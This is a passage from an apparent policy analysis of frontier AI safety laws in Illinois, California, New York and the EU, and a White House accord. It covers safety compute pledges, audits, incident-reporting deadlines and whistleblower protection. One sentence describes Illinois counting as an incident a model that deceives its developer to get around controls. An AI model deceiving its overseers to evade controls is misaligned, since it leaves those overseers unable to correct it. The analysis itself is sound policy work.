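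The Act also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which could make a voluntary promise of resources enforceable. If OpenAI had put its 20% pledge in such a framework, Illinois could have penalised it for falling short, but only if the total to which the 20% applied could be determined. The same rule gives companies a good reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks. A company can also change its framework at any time, as Anthropic changed its pledge to pause, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

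Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might break this rule by publishing an invented figure for its safety compute, though it could legally publish no figure.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Suppose a framework promised 1,000 chips to safety research and the company rented them to customers for a year instead, at the earlier example's price of $2 per chip per hour. It would earn

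1,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $17.5 million.

Even if the state were certain to discover the breach and impose the maximum first fine, the company would come out $16.5 million ahead. The fine would exceed the income only if the company took 57 chips or fewer. Bad publicity might cost it more than the fine, particularly if it was about to sell shares.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. California dropped annual independent audits from the final version of SB 53, although LegiPlex's summary of the bill, which seems to reflect an earlier draft, still lists them.

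The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the framework and disclosure rules, and assesses its "internal controls", including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff in charge. The Act does not define internal controls (DLA Piper, 2026), so one auditor might check only that someone holds the title of safety officer, while a more demanding one might conclude that an officer who has to ask the product team for chips is not empowered.

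Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions do not prevent it from hiring a more agreeable auditor the following year. The developer can also require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict their notes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify the redactions. State officials are entitled only to the redacted copy. Brundage and colleagues would let a company's board, and in some cases its regulator, see the full report. They warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so they want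 further reviews after major releases and serious incidents. A developer audited in January could reassign half its safety staff in February, and the next auditor might not examine the change for almost a year.

### California's optional verifiers

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on outside AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The state must set the criteria by 1 January 2028.

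Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary and expressly not a condition of developing or selling AI in California. A developer might still choose to be audited, because a court can consider the audit if someone later sues over harm the system caused, although the audit does not settle the case.

The law allows verifiers to accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates and regardless of the result. They must report every year any changes in their funding that affect their independence. These reports would reveal a verifier's growing dependence on one developer, but the law does not require anyone to publish what that developer spends on safety.

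### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A developer's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the jurisdiction and, in Europe, also on the kind of harm. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the state deadlines.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
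| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The American deadlines cover fewer incidents than they seem to. In Illinois, the theft of model files or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only above the high threshold in the Act's definition. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might fit that category, though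 OpenAI could dispute it. An agent that broke into a government website and took some unpublished statistics probably would not fit.

Europe's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the incidents of 2026 better. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which would have exceeded the five-day limit if European rules had applied and the breach had counted as serious. But OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office, not to Services Australia. Illinois likewise requires developers to report to state officials, and in emergencies to a suitable public authority, but not to warn the victim. A duty to warn victims would have helped the Australians more than a shorter deadline for telling a regulator.

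The deadlines also start only when the developer knows enough about an incident. In Europe the company must be aware that its model was involved, and in Illinois it must have facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company with too few people reading its logs could therefore overlook an incident for months without missing a deadline. Europe's general duty to provide appropriate resources covers the staff who manage incidents, so a regulator could in principle object to such understaffing. Samwald and colleagues also require resources for tracking and reporting incidents, but they tie the amount to an incident's severity, which gives little guidance on what to provide before one happens.

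The public may learn little under these laws. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2029.

### Employees who report problems

Employees are often the first to know when a company takes resources away from safety work. According to a California Legislature (2025) analysis, SB 53 strengthens protection for workers who report AI safety violations. Illinois forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against covered employees, or silencing them by contract, if they have good reason to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that it has violated the Act.

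Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to state or federal authorities, to their superiors, or to a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

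These protections would not have helped OpenAI's Superalignment researchers much. A refused request for chips is not in itself a specific danger, and breaking a promise violates the Act only if the promise was in the company's framework. The Act's list of protected recipients does not include journalists, so it would not have covered the researchers who described the refusals to Fortune. A finance manager who noticed the missing chips might not be a covered employee, although the state's general whistleblower law could still protect her.

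The quarterly reports to directors may be more useful. At Anthropic, for instance, the board could reverse a loan of chips to a product team if it knew about the loan. It could find out from an employee's anonymous report, provided that the employee believed in good faith that the loan created a danger of the kind the Act covers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

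The accord's three elements resemble parts of the European Code and the Illinois law, but the accord leaves companies far more discretion. OpenAI already had a safety committee when it signed. It has also presented its embedded assessments, whose terms it negotiated itself, as supporting its commitments under the accord. As Gan noted, the accord reserves no compute for safety.

A binding federal rule could eventually replace some state duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will accept compliance with designated federal standards instead of its own if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. A voluntary accord would probably not qualify.

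| Rule | Safety resources | Independence from commercial staff | Outside checking | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "Appropriate" staff, money, information and compute | A separate risk executive is one accepted way to comply | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Evaluators' resources, to the AI Office only |
| California SB 53, in force | No requirement | Description of internal governance | No compulsory audit | Framework and model reports |
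| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No requirement | Description of internal governance | No compulsory audit | Framework and model reports |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | No requirement | Auditor assesses whether responsible staff are empowered | Annual audit | Framework, model reports and redacted audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No requirement | Applies to auditors only | Voluntary | Verifiers' methods and changes in funding |
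| White House accord | No requirement | Board committee | Outside auditor, unenforceable | No known duty to publish resources |

### Developers' influence on the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of SB 315, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, said the bill formalised several measures that leading developers already followed voluntarily. A critic could take this as an admission that the law requires little change from them. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, raises the related objection that leading developers have reasons to support rules that smaller competitors find burdensome.

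The objection about small competitors is weak in this case, because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to hire an auditor. The greater worry is that developers may influence what a law leaves out. SB 315 does not require a compute minimum, a risk executive with no commercial duties or an auditor whom the company cannot replace, all of which would burden a large developer. Their absence does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic had them removed, or that legislators ever considered them. Some industry groups objected even to the audits, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, so the developers that supported the bill backed more oversight than others in the industry wanted.

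The final version of SB 813 left out both a legal protection that developers would have liked and a commission that might have made AI assessments stricter, so industry did not simply control this bill either. The March 2025 version would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) explained. A later version would have created the commission, a state body that would set standards for assessing AI. The organisation Fathom was the bill's official sponsor, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2026). One of Fathom's staff also contributed to the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, so the small group of people who design AI audits has some influence over the laws that create demand for them.

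Other businesses have interests too. HackerOne profits from helping companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. It commented on drafts of the European Code, and in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* it notes with satisfaction that the final text includes many of its recommendations. The Code recommends bug bounties, which are a sensible precaution.

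Legislators who excluded everyone with a commercial interest would lose knowledge they need. Under the Code, evaluators should receive, among other things, a model's internal activations and a version without its usual safeguards. Someone who had never tested a frontier model might have asked only for "access", which a company could have provided through an ordinary customer account. Developers also know which records of compute use they already keep and which would take months to create.

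The EU tried to get this knowledge without letting companies write the text. Independent experts drafted the Code, and more than 1,000 interested parties commented on it. The resulting Code is the only one of these rules that mentions compute for safety staff, though it does not set a minimum share.

California will rely on developers more directly. The working groups that help set the criteria for verifiers under SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. If one engineer claims that a record is impossible to keep, a competitor whose company keeps it can say so. But competitors are less likely to challenge one another where they share an interest, such as in keeping audits cheap and budgets private. The law requires the state to consider how verifiers manage their conflicts of interest, but it has no such provision for working group members, who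 may own shares in the companies that the verifiers will assess.
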